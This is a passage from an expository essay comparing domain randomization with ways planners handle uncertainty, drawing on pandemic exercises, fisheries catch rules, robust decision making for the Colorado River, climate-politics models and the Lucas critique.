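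Forecasts about society often fail together. In the study of energy costs, all methods underestimated progress for almost all technologies, and its abstract attributes this to changes across the whole sector. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes a caution that the study covered correlated technologies and one particular period. In an evacuation, a loss of trust in the city could lower compliance, delay departures and reduce the use of buses at the same time. A planner should include a version in which all three happen, because independent draws would rarely produce one.

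The calculation is also too pessimistic when some parameters hardly matter. Coverage requires reality to behave like a simulated version, not to match it in every number. If only three of the ten parameters affect which plan is best, the chance of coverage rises from 11% to 51%. A true value just outside its range may also be harmless. If the range for compliance ends at 95% and the true figure is 96%, the plan will probably still work.

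Planners can vary the parameters, as in the COVID-19 simulation of Trott and colleagues, to see which ones matter and are worth measuring. It is safer to vary them together than one at a time, because two that are harmless separately may matter in combination. But this check would not have revealed the importance of eating in the urban society.

### Possibilities that nobody listed

Economists use "unawareness" to mean not having thought of a possibility, as opposed to considering it unlikely. Their usual model of uncertainty starts with a complete list of possible states of the world, and a person's knowledge consists of which states they can rule out. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that, under a few plausible conditions, such a model cannot represent someone who knows some things and is unaware of others. Domain randomization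 has the same limitation because it also starts with a list of possibilities fixed in advance.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that people who discover a new possibility should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Suppose a city thinks there is a 75% chance that residents stay behind because they lack cars and a 25% chance that they distrust its orders. It then realizes that a locked gate may be blocking their road, and gives this a probability of 20%. The other two probabilities fall to 60% and 20%, so the first explanation is still three times as likely as the second. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that this rule does not always hold, because a discovery can also change the relative probabilities of the old possibilities.

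Neither view helps a planner find the gate before the fire. One practical step is to have two groups list the variables separately. If each lists 20 and only 10 appear on both lists, each group has found half of what the other found. This suggests that each has found about half of all the variables, so there are about 40 in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly. The estimate will be too low if both groups overlook the same things, as people with the same training probably will.

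A planner who knows that the list is incomplete can also prepare for what it leaves out. Contracts are incomplete too, because none can cover every event. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) focuses on who has the right to decide in cases that the contract omits. An evacuation plan can similarly name an official who may depart from it, and keep some buses in reserve. A simulation will tend to undervalue both measures, because they cost money in every version and are most useful in situations that no version contains.

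### Structural error in a fish pond

Even a complete list of variables does not specify how they affect each other. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that a small error in a model's equations can make its probabilities useless, and that varying the model's inputs will not reveal the problem.

Their example is a pond of fish. Let x be the number of fish as a share of the largest possible number, and let y = x(1 − x). In simplified notation, the model and the true rule for the next generation are

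model: next x = 4y

truth: next x = 3.92y + 0.32y²

The model and the true rule never differ by more than 0.005 over a single generation. If the pond starts at 0.3, the model gives 0.840 for the next generation and the true rule gives 0.837. After eight generations, the model gives 0.45 and the true rule gives 0.35. After ten, the model gives 0.04, an almost empty pond, while the true rule still gives about 0.35.

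An analyst who is unsure of the starting number of fish can run the model from many starting values and turn the results into probabilities. But every run uses the wrong equation, so the probabilities can be badly wrong. Frigg and colleagues show that someone who offers bets at these odds can soon lose all their money. Replacing the 4 in the equation with another fixed number would not correct the model, because the right number depends on how many fish there are.

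Other philosophers doubt that the problem is so general. Goodwin and Winsberg (2016) object in *Missing the Forest for the Fish* that an example chosen for its instability is weak evidence about other models, and that whether a model is good enough depends on the question it is used to answer. A model can be wrong about the tenth generation and still give a good estimate of the average over a century. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019) argue in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* that the mathematics does not show such failures to be common.

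Two further replies follow from how domain randomization works. First, a policy can observe the pond in every generation and adjust its actions, so it needs a good forecast for only one generation, where the error is at most 0.005. Such adjustment is why robots can manage with imperfect simulators, but it requires frequent observations and decisions that can still be changed.

The second reply is to randomize the equation's errors. The true rule is the same as the model with a growth number that varies between 3.92 and 4 as the number of fish changes. A trainer who draws a new growth number from this range every generation, instead of once per run, will include the true behaviour among the possibilities. The random forces in the robot hand's training had the same purpose. The trainer still has to know roughly how large the error is, and a plan that works for every sequence of errors may be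 very cautious.

Both replies work best for small errors in the right variables. They do not help with a process missing from the model, such as eating, whose effect on disease may be large and follow its own pattern. Scenario methods designed for deep uncertainty are used to find the conditions under which a plan would fail, but a model or a person must still supply those conditions.

### Pandemic exercises before 2020

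Governments also rehearse with people instead of computer programs. Before COVID-19, officials in the United States and Britain practised for a pandemic and recorded what went wrong, so we can compare their lists with what happened in the real one.

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion pandemic exercise from January to August 2019. In its scenario, a new influenza virus spread from China, made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. Twelve states and many federal agencies took part. According to the department's draft report of October 2019, participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and states had trouble requesting supplies. The country could not produce enough protective equipment and ventilators, and states and cities disagreed about closing schools. All of these problems occurred again within six months.

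Britain's Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, also simulated an influenza pandemic. Public Health England's report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Local officials doubted that social care could cope if hospitals moved patients out to free up beds. In the spring of 2020, hospitals in England discharged many patients into care homes, often without testing them for the virus.

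These warnings are impressive, although a long list of weaknesses is likely to include some that later matter. The exercises were best at finding problems in how existing organizations would work together under pressure. The participants held the actual jobs in real life, so nobody had to write rules for how a state official would react to a confusing form.

Most of the gaps in the exercises came from choosing influenza. Both countries held stocks of antiviral drugs for it, and British plans assumed that it would spread whatever the government did. Cygnus began in the seventh week of the outbreak, too late to contain it. Participants therefore did not practise building a mass testing system, tracing contacts on a large scale or ordering healthy people to stay at home for months. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded in its first report, *Resilience and Preparedness*, that the country had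 prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticized the government for planning to cope with the effects of a disease while giving too little thought to preventing its spread.

In February 2016, British health officials also held a smaller exercise, Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. They discussed contact tracing and quarantine, and recommended further work on both. But the national strategy, written in 2011, remained focused on influenza. In domain randomization terms, officials had sampled a scenario much closer to reality but had hardly trained the plan on it.

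The government also failed to act on many of the lessons from Cygnus. The Inquiry found that some of the work stopped when officials had to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Participants could not have discovered this during the exercise, because it ended before anyone had to find the staff and money to fix the problems it had revealed.

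## Fisheries: catch rules rehearsed across many simulated futures

Fisheries managers have gone further than the organizers of the pandemic exercises. Since the late 1980s, they have tested rules for setting catch limits in many simulated versions of a fishery, then applied the rules they chose to real fisheries. This method, called management strategy evaluation, is the closest thing to a long-running trial of domain randomization in a system where people, including crews, companies and governments, affect the result.

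*Management strategy evaluation*, by Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, traces the method's first practical use to South Africa, where scientists used it to choose catch rules for anchovy and later sardine. The International Whaling Commission adopted the method soon afterwards, and Australia has used it widely.

### From simulated fish to a catch limit

The policy here is the catch rule, which turns data about the fish into the next catch limit. A typical evaluation goes like this:

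1. Officials and the fishing industry decide what they want, such as large catches, steady catches and a low risk of depleting the stock (the fish population that they manage as a unit).
2. Scientists build many models of the stock and the fleet. They fit each model to past data and reject those that the data contradict.
3. In each model, a program generates the data that managers would receive, including the errors found in real surveys and catch reports.
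4. A candidate rule uses only these data to set a catch limit.
5. The simulated fleet takes its catch, which may exceed the limit, and the model calculates how many fish are left.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5, usually for 10 to 20 simulated years and for longer with whales. It runs each rule in each model 100 times or more, with different random events.
7. Officials compare the results and choose a rule that does acceptably across the models. This step resembles robust decision making, a method from public planning.

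A rule can adapt because it receives new data every simulated year. If the stock is smaller than expected, the surveys eventually reflect this and the rule lowers the limit. Punt and colleagues note that a forecast with a fixed catch overestimates the risk because it leaves out this correction.

People write most catch rules by hand and then tune a few numbers, whereas robot policies are usually neural networks. Simple rules often do well. *Tips and tricks in designing management procedures* (Rademeyer, Plagányi and Butterworth, 2007) describes a comparison for South African hake in which a rule with a crude population model beat one with a more realistic model, which reacted too much to noise in the data.

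Fisheries managers also rarely combine their aims into one score. Punt and colleagues report that attempts have mostly failed, because decision-makers want to know how each rule performs on each aim. South Africa handled disagreement over one such trade-off in an unusual way. Boats that fish for anchovy also catch young sardine, so a larger anchovy catch leaves fewer adult sardine to catch later. For a time, managers let each company choose its balance between the two species, calculated the catch limits that balance would allow, and gave the company its share of them. The national limits were the sum of these shares.

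### Reference sets and robustness tests

Scientists usually divide their models into two groups. They base the choice of rule mainly on the reference set, which contains plausible models that differ in the ways that matter most. Rademeyer and colleagues describe a reference set for South African hake, which consists of two species that commercial catch records do not distinguish. It combines two limits on natural deaths, three assumptions about how early catches were split between the species, and four limits on how well a depleted stock still produces young, for a total of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 models.

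Robustness tests cover possibilities that are less likely or that matter less, such as a survey that stops or a lasting change in the sea. *Meeting of SWGSM* (2026), from ICCAT, the body that manages Atlantic tunas, describes such tests for western Atlantic skipjack, which vary the assumptions about the stock's productivity. The hake scientists began with 28 robustness tests and set aside those whose results hardly differed from those of the reference set. A large drop in performance in these tests is a reason to reconsider a rule, though the rule does not have to excel in them.

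A committee may also weight the models by plausibility. In one procedure, members propose weights independently, then negotiate. The International Whaling Commission sorts its simulations into high, medium and low plausibility and ignores those rated low. Rademeyer and colleagues advise against choosing the rule that does best in the worst case, because it may give up a lot of catch to guard against an unlikely model. But they warn that a weighted average can hide a rule's failure in such a model, as it did in Chen and colleagues' example with 405 versions. They recommend telling decision-makers about these failures before they choose a rule.

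### People in the simulations

The models include several kinds of human and institutional uncertainty. The examples in the table come from Punt and colleagues and Rademeyer and colleagues.

| Uncertainty | What the simulation does |
|---|---|
| Fleets exceed the limit, throw fish back dead or sell them illegally | Removes more fish than the limit allows |
| Past catch reports are wrong | Fits the models to different catch histories |
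| Officials adjust or ignore the advice | Replaces the rule's limit with another |
| Other countries do not follow the rule | For Pacific sardine, applies the rule only to the United States, although Mexico and Canada fish the same stock |
| Surveys stop or become less frequent | Withholds data from the rule |
| People who benefit from the limit influence the survey | For bowhead whales, times surveys to obtain the highest limit |

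In some fisheries, the difference between the intended measures and what people did affected the results more than any other uncertainty. Even so, most simulations treat people as a source of error. The program can add 10% for a fleet that always catches 10% too much. But if crews hide more fish whenever the limit gets tighter, the size of the error depends on the rule, and the fishery is a reacting environment. The bowhead test is a rare example that includes such a motive.

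Walter, Peterson and colleagues write in *When to conduct, and when not to conduct, management strategy evaluations* (2023) that modellers usually leave out social and economic processes. Walter and colleagues expect people's responses to climate change to be harder to simulate than the responses of fish. They also think many management problems are impossible to test by simulation, or would take too long to test before a decision is due.

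Punt and colleagues' checklist of uncertainties omits changes in the law and a country's withdrawal from a treaty. But the United States revised its fisheries law in 2006, and in 2011 managers had to add new limits to the plan for Pacific sardine, whose catch rule dated from 1998. The sardine test in which only one country follows the rule could partly represent a withdrawal, but it would not show whether a low catch limit makes a country more likely to leave.

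### How much bias a saithe rule can tolerate

Managers never know exactly how many fish there are, and their estimates can be too high year after year. Goto, Devine and colleagues (2020), in *A precautionary solution to estimation bias in shaping safe harvest boundaries*, measured how much of this bias the rules for North Sea saithe, a relative of cod, could tolerate. They simulated 1,000 versions of the stock over 21 years. The main rule sets the fishing rate F from B, the estimated weight of the adult fish:

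F = 0.35 if B is at least 250,000 tonnes

F = 0.35 × B/250,000 if B is lower

The catch limit is roughly F times the estimated stock. When the stock is below the threshold, an overestimate raises both F and the stock figure it is multiplied by. If the true stock is 200,000 tonnes, the rule should set F at 0.28 and allow a catch of about 56,000 tonnes. If the estimate is 18% too high, the rule sets F at 0.33 and applies it to 236,000 tonnes, which allows about 78,000 tonnes, or 39% too much.

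Goto and colleagues counted a rule as safe if the chance of the stock falling below 107,297 tonnes, the level below which they expect the fish to reproduce less well, stayed at or below 5% in every year. They added errors of 10 to 50% to the estimates of stock size and fishing rate. They describe the rules as robust to a bias of 10–30%, but in finer tests the main rule stayed safe only up to an 18% overestimate of the stock and a 24% underestimate of the fishing rate. With larger errors, catches rose at first, but catch limits later swung more and more widely from year to year, which caused most of the long-term risk to the stock. Capping the yearly change in the limit helped somewhat, but it also slowed cuts when the stock was falling.

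The team then searched for safer rules by trying 192 combinations of threshold and maximum fishing rate at each level of bias. As the overestimate grew, the share of safe combinations fell from 84% to 29%. The best remaining rules raised the threshold by up to 60,000 tonnes and lowered the fishing rate by up to 0.10. In this case, the extra caution changed long-term catches by no more than 3%. But to choose such a rule, managers would first have to suspect the bias and have a rough idea of its size.

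### A tuna rule tested on false records

Japan, Australia and New Zealand introduced a global quota for southern bluefin tuna in the early 1980s and lowered it during the decade, but TRAFFIC's *A review of the southern bluefin tuna fishery* reports that this did not stop the stock's decline. In 1994, the three countries established the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna. Its members struggled for almost a decade to agree on catch limits because they disagreed about the state of the stock. *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010) reports that the Commission began to develop a catch rule in 2002 to get past this problem. The members would agree on the rule in advance, and the rule would then set the limit from the data.

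The scientists recommended a rule in 2005, and the Commission adopted it. Independent reviews then found that longline vessels, which fish with long lines of baited hooks, had been catching large amounts of unreported tuna for at least 15 years. Basson, Polacheck and Davies (2007), in *The management procedure*, explain why this destroyed confidence in the tests. The models depended heavily on recorded catches and on the catch rate, the number of fish caught for a given amount of fishing. Unreported catches could make both wrong. All the candidate rules also relied on the catch rate from Japanese logbooks, so the same false reports could distort both the models and the rule.

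The scientists had known before the reviews that the records of past catches might be wrong and that they should test for this. But they could not agree on how to do so, so the tests assumed that the records were exact. In domain randomization terms, they gave the parameter a range of zero width. Anyone who negotiates ranges among governments could make the same mistake, especially if a wider range implies that one of them has cheated.

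Correcting the records afterwards was also difficult. The reviewers had estimated the missing catch from market data, assuming a constant share of the tuna passed through the markets. They could not tell how large the missing fish were or how much the catch rate was affected. Basson and colleagues considered running the models with many alternative histories, but six kinds of data were in doubt, and three versions of each would give 729 combinations. They also considered treating the reported catch as a minimum and estimating the rest as an unknown quantity. They still favoured a simulation-tested rule, provided somebody verified the data it used.

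### The rule of 2011

The Commission adopted a new rule in 2011. Hillary, Preece and colleagues (2015), in *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks*, call it the first thoroughly tested rule for an internationally managed tuna stock. The tests covered pessimistic and optimistic views of the stock and doubts about the data. The rule reset the catch limit every three years using two measures of abundance, the longline catch rate and an aerial survey of young fish. A simple population model smoothed out random changes in both.

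The target was a 70% chance of rebuilding the stock to 20% of its unfished level by 2035. This percentage depends on which models the scientists included and how they weighted them, and Punt and colleagues caution that such figures are less reliable than the middle of the range. They also report that the scientists agreed much more easily when they used a set of models instead of arguing over the best one.

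A rule that runs from 2011 to 2035 and resets the limit every three years makes only about eight decisions, far too few for the transfer theorems to guarantee anything useful. But the rule controls a single quantity, the stock changes slowly, and a limit that turns out too high can usually be lowered before the stock collapses.

The aerial survey ended in 2018, so the rule lost one of its two inputs. In 2019 the Commission replaced it with a rule that uses the catch rate and two kinds of genetic data. For the first, scientists take tissue from two-year-old fish, release them and look for the same DNA in later catches to estimate the number of young fish. For the second, they count parent-offspring and half-sibling pairs among their samples to estimate the number of adults. The tests of this rule also allowed for some unreported catch. At the same time, the Commission raised the target to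 30% of the unfished level by 2035 and changed the required probability of reaching it to 50%.

### Checking whether the fishery is still in range

The tuna rule comes with an "exceptional circumstances" provision, a regular check on whether the simulations still cover real conditions. *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2025) describes its three steps. Each year, scientists compare the stock, the fleet, the catches and the data with the conditions in the simulations. If something is outside the tested range, they judge how serious it is. They then recommend whether to change the catch limit, collect more information or design a new rule. The table shows some of the 2025 findings.

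| Observation | Compared with the tests | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission cut funding for genetic tagging and changed how the rule uses the data | Outside | Serious for the rule; test a new one if the change continues |
| No tagging took place in 2020 | Outside | Minor, because the rule can run with a missing year |
| The catch rate in 2024 was the highest since the series began in 1969 | At the edge | Investigate; low risk to the stock |
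| Countries outside the Commission may have caught some tuna | Inside | No change |

The most serious problem arose when the institution that had adopted the rule made a budget decision that changed the data the rule needed. The fish had behaved as expected. A city plan could fail in the same way if a later government closed the office that counted traffic.

The high catch rate is harder to interpret. It could mean that there are more tuna, but the Japanese fleet now fishes in fewer places, and the statistical model assigns high values to some of the unfished areas. Vessels may also be keeping more small fish as their quotas grow. Preece and colleagues found that the catch rate was the main reason the rule recommended a higher limit for 2027–2029.

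In 2026, the Commission's scientists ruled that the catch rate for 2025 was an exceptional circumstance. According to CCSBT, the Commission's website, they nevertheless kept the recommended limit of 23,647 tonnes, 3,000 more than before, because the trend was positive and they considered the risk low. This reasoning is partly circular, since the positive trend is in the measure that was in doubt. The decision still seems reasonable, because the genetic data available in 2025 also pointed to a growing stock and the rule limits each increase to 3,000 tonnes.

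The check can detect departures only in quantities that people measure. Vessels hid catches for at least 15 years before the 2005 reviews, and comparing the official data with the simulations might not have exposed the hidden catches. The check also becomes less sensitive as the tested ranges widen, because fewer observations fall outside them.

Many fisheries have no such provision. The Pacific sardine rule used from 1998 to 2012 lacked one, and it set the limit by this formula:

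limit = (stock − 150,000 tonnes) × fraction × 0.87

The fraction used to set the sardine catch limit varied between 5 and 15% with the water temperature at a pier in California, because sardine had seemed to breed better in warm years. With a stock of a million tonnes, the temperature could raise the limit from about 37,000 to 111,000 tonnes. A workshop in 2013 concluded that the pier temperature no longer tracked most offshore measurements. The simulations had assumed a link between temperature and breeding, so varying the other parameters could not reveal that the pier temperature had become a poor guide to breeding. Managers revised the rule in 2014.

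### How much credit the rule deserves

The tuna stock has recovered faster than planned. It was at 23% of its unfished level in 2023 and, according to the 2026 assessment, is now at 28%, with a plausible range of 21–37%. (These figures measure the stock's capacity to reproduce, which counts older fish more heavily than spawning weight, the measure used before 2017.) CCSBT expects the stock to reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years early. The fishing rate is about 55% of the rate that would produce the largest sustainable catch.

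Members have mostly kept to the limits. They reported a catch of 18,891 tonnes in 2025, when the limit was 20,647. CCSBT (2025) records that Indonesia exceeded its share by a total of 457 tonnes in 2019 and 2020, and is making up for this with smaller catches until 2026.

INFOFISH's *How harvest strategies are revolutionising fisheries* (2024), a trade magazine article, credits rules like this one with rebuilding stocks while allowing larger catches. But there is no second stock of southern bluefin tuna, managed without a rule, to compare with this one. The exposure of the unreported catches also changed the fishery shortly before 2011. Walter and colleagues point out that stocks often recover when people fish less, so a fixed limit that was equally low and well enforced might have rebuilt the tuna too.

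Comparing many fisheries would not easily settle the question either. Walter and colleagues observe that this kind of testing is often done for the most valuable fisheries, which usually have good management already. Those fisheries might have done better than others even without rules tested in simulation.

The rule can more plausibly be credited with helping the countries agree on how much to fish than with rebuilding the stock. Quotas in the 1980s did not stop the decline, and in the 1990s the countries could hardly agree on quotas. Since 2011, they have had an accepted way to turn new data into a catch limit, and they have been able to raise catches while the stock kept growing. Lower catches probably caused most of the recovery, and the rule helped governments accept them and keep to them for 15 years.

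## Public planning and central banking across many scenarios and models

Fisheries committees compare catch rules in many simulated futures and then choose a rule themselves. Public planners have a more general procedure, robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1990s. It grew out of an argument at RAND about war simulations. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the coming war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations gave insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what use such insight was. Robust decision making later offered an answer, since its aim, as Lempert (2025) describes it in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, is better decisions rather than better predictions.

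### From a plan to the conditions in which it fails

A study usually goes through these steps more than once:

1. Planners and the people affected list the available actions, the uncertainties outside their control, their goals, and the models that connect all three.
2. Analysts run one or more plans through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with different values for the uncertainties.
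3. A program searches the results for a short description of the futures in which a plan fails.
4. The participants compare the plans and discuss what each one gives up.
5. They revise the plans, often by adding triggers for later changes, and test them again.

Step 3 is the least familiar. Suppose an evacuation plan fails in 2,000 of 10,000 simulated fires. The program might find that the plan fails in 1,500 of the 1,800 fires in which fewer than 40% of residents comply and the order comes over four hours late. These fires then include 75% of all failures, and the plan fails in 83% of them. A longer list of conditions would fit the failures better but would be harder to remember and discuss.

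The planners could speed up the orders, which would make the dangerous combination less likely, or keep buses ready in case it occurs anyway. They could also set a trigger, such as sending the buses if few cars have left after an hour.

To compare plans, analysts often use regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. In the earlier example, plan A gets 95% of residents out if two agencies share information and 50% if they do not, while plan B gets 75% and 72% out. A's largest regret is 22 points and B's is 20, so B is slightly better by this measure. Analysts can also count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below some limit, which gives less weight to extreme cases. These measures can rank the same plans differently, so the participants have to decide which measure to use.

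### Who reads the failures

Domain randomization and robust decision making both run a policy through many simulated versions of a task. In domain randomization, a program then adjusts the policy to raise a single average score, without anyone needing to examine the failures. Robust decision making relies on people to examine the failures, revise the plan and choose which plan to adopt.

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, notes that methods of this kind often have no rule for picking the best action. He argues that they mainly help with the earlier task of working out which actions, possibilities and outcomes to consider. In one of his examples, analysts ask which changes in temperature and rainfall would make Boston's reservoirs miss a target of 95% reliability. This divides all future climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". The planners then only have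 to judge how likely the dry group is, which is much easier than forecasting the local climate in detail. The drawback is that "too dry" covers everything from a slight shortage to a disaster.

Human choice clearly helps when people disagree about goals, because nobody has to merge the goals into one score. Participants may also support the same plan for different reasons, without first agreeing on a forecast. Someone reviewing the failures may also notice that the simulator lacks something, as the emergency team did when it saw a graduation ceremony without families.

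But people can compare only a handful of plans, far too few to tune a robot hand. Some recent studies therefore come very close to domain randomization. They use a program to search for trigger rules that work well across many futures and for several goals, and leave only the final choice to people.

### The Colorado River in 23,508 futures

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. A 1922 compact divides 15 million acre-feet a year equally between the upper and lower states (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), and a later treaty allotted Mexico another 1.5 million. In 2010, the states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation began studying whether the river could meet these demands until 2060. They used robust decision making to find weaknesses and compare remedies, and published the results in 2012.

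The simulator calculated flows and the levels of 12 reservoirs month by month. The analysts combined many possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for water demand and two for operating the reservoirs, which gave 23,508 futures. That total implies 1,959 river-flow sequences but only 12 combinations of the social factors, water demand and reservoir operation.

One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, above an elevation of 1,000 feet. In the search for failures, current management was likely to miss this goal if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. Similar conditions had occurred in the historical record.

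The participants then put together four portfolios of remedies, such as desalination, reuse of wastewater, and conservation in cities and on farms. They designed one to favour reliable supply and another to favour the environment. The third combined all the remedies in those two, and the fourth included only the remedies they shared. Each portfolio listed its remedies in order. Every simulated year, the program checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow over the previous five years, and carried out the next remedy if they fell below set trigger values.

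In futures with a declining supply, Lake Mead was critically low in the fewest years under the inclusive and reliability portfolios, which cost $5.5 to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio cost $4.75 to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. No portfolio was best in every future, and some still resulted in too little investment in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. The states and the bureau then developed the options with the least regret instead of adopting a whole portfolio.

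Bloom's 2015 RAND dissertation examined how managers could change their minds as evidence came in. One simulated manager starts out believing there is a 25% chance that the supply will decline severely, and revises that estimate after each decade of flow data. If conditions were only as dry as in a past dry period, the region would need about 2.1 million acre-feet of new supply or savings a year by 2030. In a severe decline, it would need more than 3.6 million in the following decade. Bloom also found that if a severe decline was about 30% likely, the study's remedies would probably not be enough, and the region would need bigger changes, such as new ways of pricing and trading water.

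### What happened to the river

The river has since moved towards the dry end of the simulations. Its flow has been about 20% lower since 2000 than in the 20th century (Gardner, 2026, *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water*). If the earlier average was about 15 million acre-feet, this leaves about 12 million, roughly the level in Bloom's example of a severe decline. Both main reservoirs fell to record lows in August 2026. *Shrinking Lake Powell and Lake Mead Water Levels Spark New Record* (Trapnell, 2026) puts Lake Mead at 1,038 feet at the end of September, 38 feet above the study's limit.

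The DMDU Society's *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) calls the severity and length of the drought unexpected, but the wide range of flows in the 2012 simulations had included futures this dry, so the states had warning in time to prepare.

The states had much more trouble agreeing on who should use less water. After years of stalled negotiations, the federal government published its own plan in July 2026 (Cohen, 2026, *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan*). In August, the Interior Department (2026) issued operating rules for 2027 and 2028 and a broader ten-year framework. Nevada sued over the cuts, which could take up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet, or 71% (Heath, 2026, *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*).

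In the 2012 simulation, the manager carried out the next remedy whenever a trigger went off, and no state objected, stalled or went to court. A planner could have added a random delay of 0 to 15 years between trigger and action, which might have favoured remedies that one state can carry out alone. But the delay probably depends on the remedy, since states fight harder over large cuts, and drawing the delay independently would miss that dependence.

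The bureau used related methods again for the new rules. The website of the modelling software, RiverWare (2026), describes running each option on 400 sequences of river flow. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) calls future flow the "primary driver" of how each option performs. Some experts still thought the draft did not allow for enough scarcity, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026). The bureau's final *Executive Summary* warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts may not stabilize the reservoirs.

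We can't tell from this evidence whether robust decision making led to better choices than ordinary planning would have. We can't observe what would have happened on the Colorado River without the 2012 study, and the states carried out only some of the remedies. More generally, researchers have tested in laboratories and in the field whether the method's charts and procedures help people, but there is very little evidence on how the resulting plans performed years later.

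### Politics as a set of parameters

Some studies model how governments react to events. In a RAND example that Lempert uses, a government taxes carbon emissions in 1,611 simulated futures and returns the tax to its starting level whenever the economy enters a recession. A tax combined with subsidies for clean technology does well in a wider range of futures than a tax alone. But the government reacts to recessions in the same way in every future.

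Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, went further and varied the political response itself. They divided the population into supporters of climate measures, opponents and people who are neutral. A simulated year then goes roughly as follows:

1. People compare the weather with what they consider normal. In some runs, they remember only the last eight years, so slow warming is hard to notice.
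2. Some change their opinion because of the weather, the people around them or existing laws.
3. The government raises or lowers a carbon price according to the balance of opinion. A parameter called status quo bias sets how large a majority it needs and how slowly it moves.
4. The carbon price and people's own behaviour change emissions, which change the climate and so the weather that people experience later.

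Another parameter controls whether past measures make further ones easier or harder. For example, a new wind industry may lobby for more measures, or threatened companies may fight back. This is a reacting environment in which opinion, law and climate all affect one another.

To narrow the ranges, Moore and colleagues ran parts of the model 20,000 times, starting each run in 2013, and compared the results with opinion surveys and carbon prices from nine wealthy countries up to 2020. They gave more weight to parameter values that reproduced the data better, which narrowed the ranges of nine parameters. They based two more on the effect of Sweden's carbon tax on its emissions, and left the other 11 at ranges they had set without comparing model runs with data. They then drew values for all 22 parameters 100,000 times, ran the model to 2100 with each set, and used a program to sort the results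 into five groups.

| Group | Share of runs | Warming by 2091–2100 | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Parameters close to average |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | Support spreads fast, and technology works well |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Similar carbon prices to the modal path, but weak technology |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | People get used to warming, and governments respond slowly |
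| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | Opposing groups rarely mix, and governments respond slowly |

The most influential parameters included how easily people persuade one another, how separate the opinion groups are and how strongly governments favor the status quo. The lead author told UC Davis, in *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change*, that small changes in political responsiveness can sometimes drastically change emissions over the century. The team found such tipping points, but with parameter values it had picked to produce them. One of these, in which personal choices set off a broad political change, seemed rare once the data had narrowed the parameter ranges.

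The model shows that planners can express public opinion and institutional inertia as numbers and partly fit them to data. It is less convincing as a guide to how likely each future is, because the shares in the table depend on the ranges, and the data provided little information about the political parameters beyond some evidence of status quo bias. When the team left out one year at a time and predicted it from the rest, the typical error was $2.50 for the carbon price and 5.4 percentage points for opinion. This test only involved filling gaps in an eight-year record, which is far easier than forecasting the next 80 years.

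Averaging over countries also hides political events. Australia, one of the nine, repealed its carbon price in 2014 after a change of government, but this hardly shows in an average dominated by larger countries. The model has no elections or parties, and each run holds status quo bias constant until 2100. Moore and colleagues say they did not explore reforms to political institutions, so none of the 100,000 runs includes a country that changes its voting system or loses its independent courts.

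The study also stops short of domain randomization, because it does not train or test a policy. The carbon price is a result of the simulation, not something a planner controls. Using the model for planning would require adding a decision-maker, such as a government that can pay a dividend from the carbon tax to win support, and testing its choices across the runs.

### The Lucas critique

Central banks have faced the problem of a reacting environment for longer than most planners. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one public policy will change under another, because people behave differently when they expect the government to act differently.

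Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for decades, with random ups and downs, and everyone expects 2%. When inflation is unexpectedly high, companies see their prices rise faster than their wage costs and hire more people. Economists look at the records and find

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

so unemployment is 5% when inflation is 2%, and 4% when inflation is 4%. The government decides to aim for 4% inflation permanently. At first, unemployment falls to 4%. Then workers and companies come to expect 4% and build it into wages, and unemployment returns to 5%. The relation is now 7 − 0.5 × inflation, and the country has more inflation with nothing to show for it.

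Randomizing the numbers in the first equation would not have helped. A planner could draw the 6 from a range of 5 to 8 and the 0.5 from a range of 0.2 to 0.8, but in every version higher inflation would still permanently lower unemployment. The equation has no term for what people expect, which is a structural error. The correct relation in this example is

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

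Now the planner can randomize how fast expectations catch up. The gain from higher inflation is temporary whether they take one year or ten, and a policy trained on these versions would learn that. As with performative prediction, the remedy is to simulate how people respond to the rule, which works only if the simulated response has the right form.

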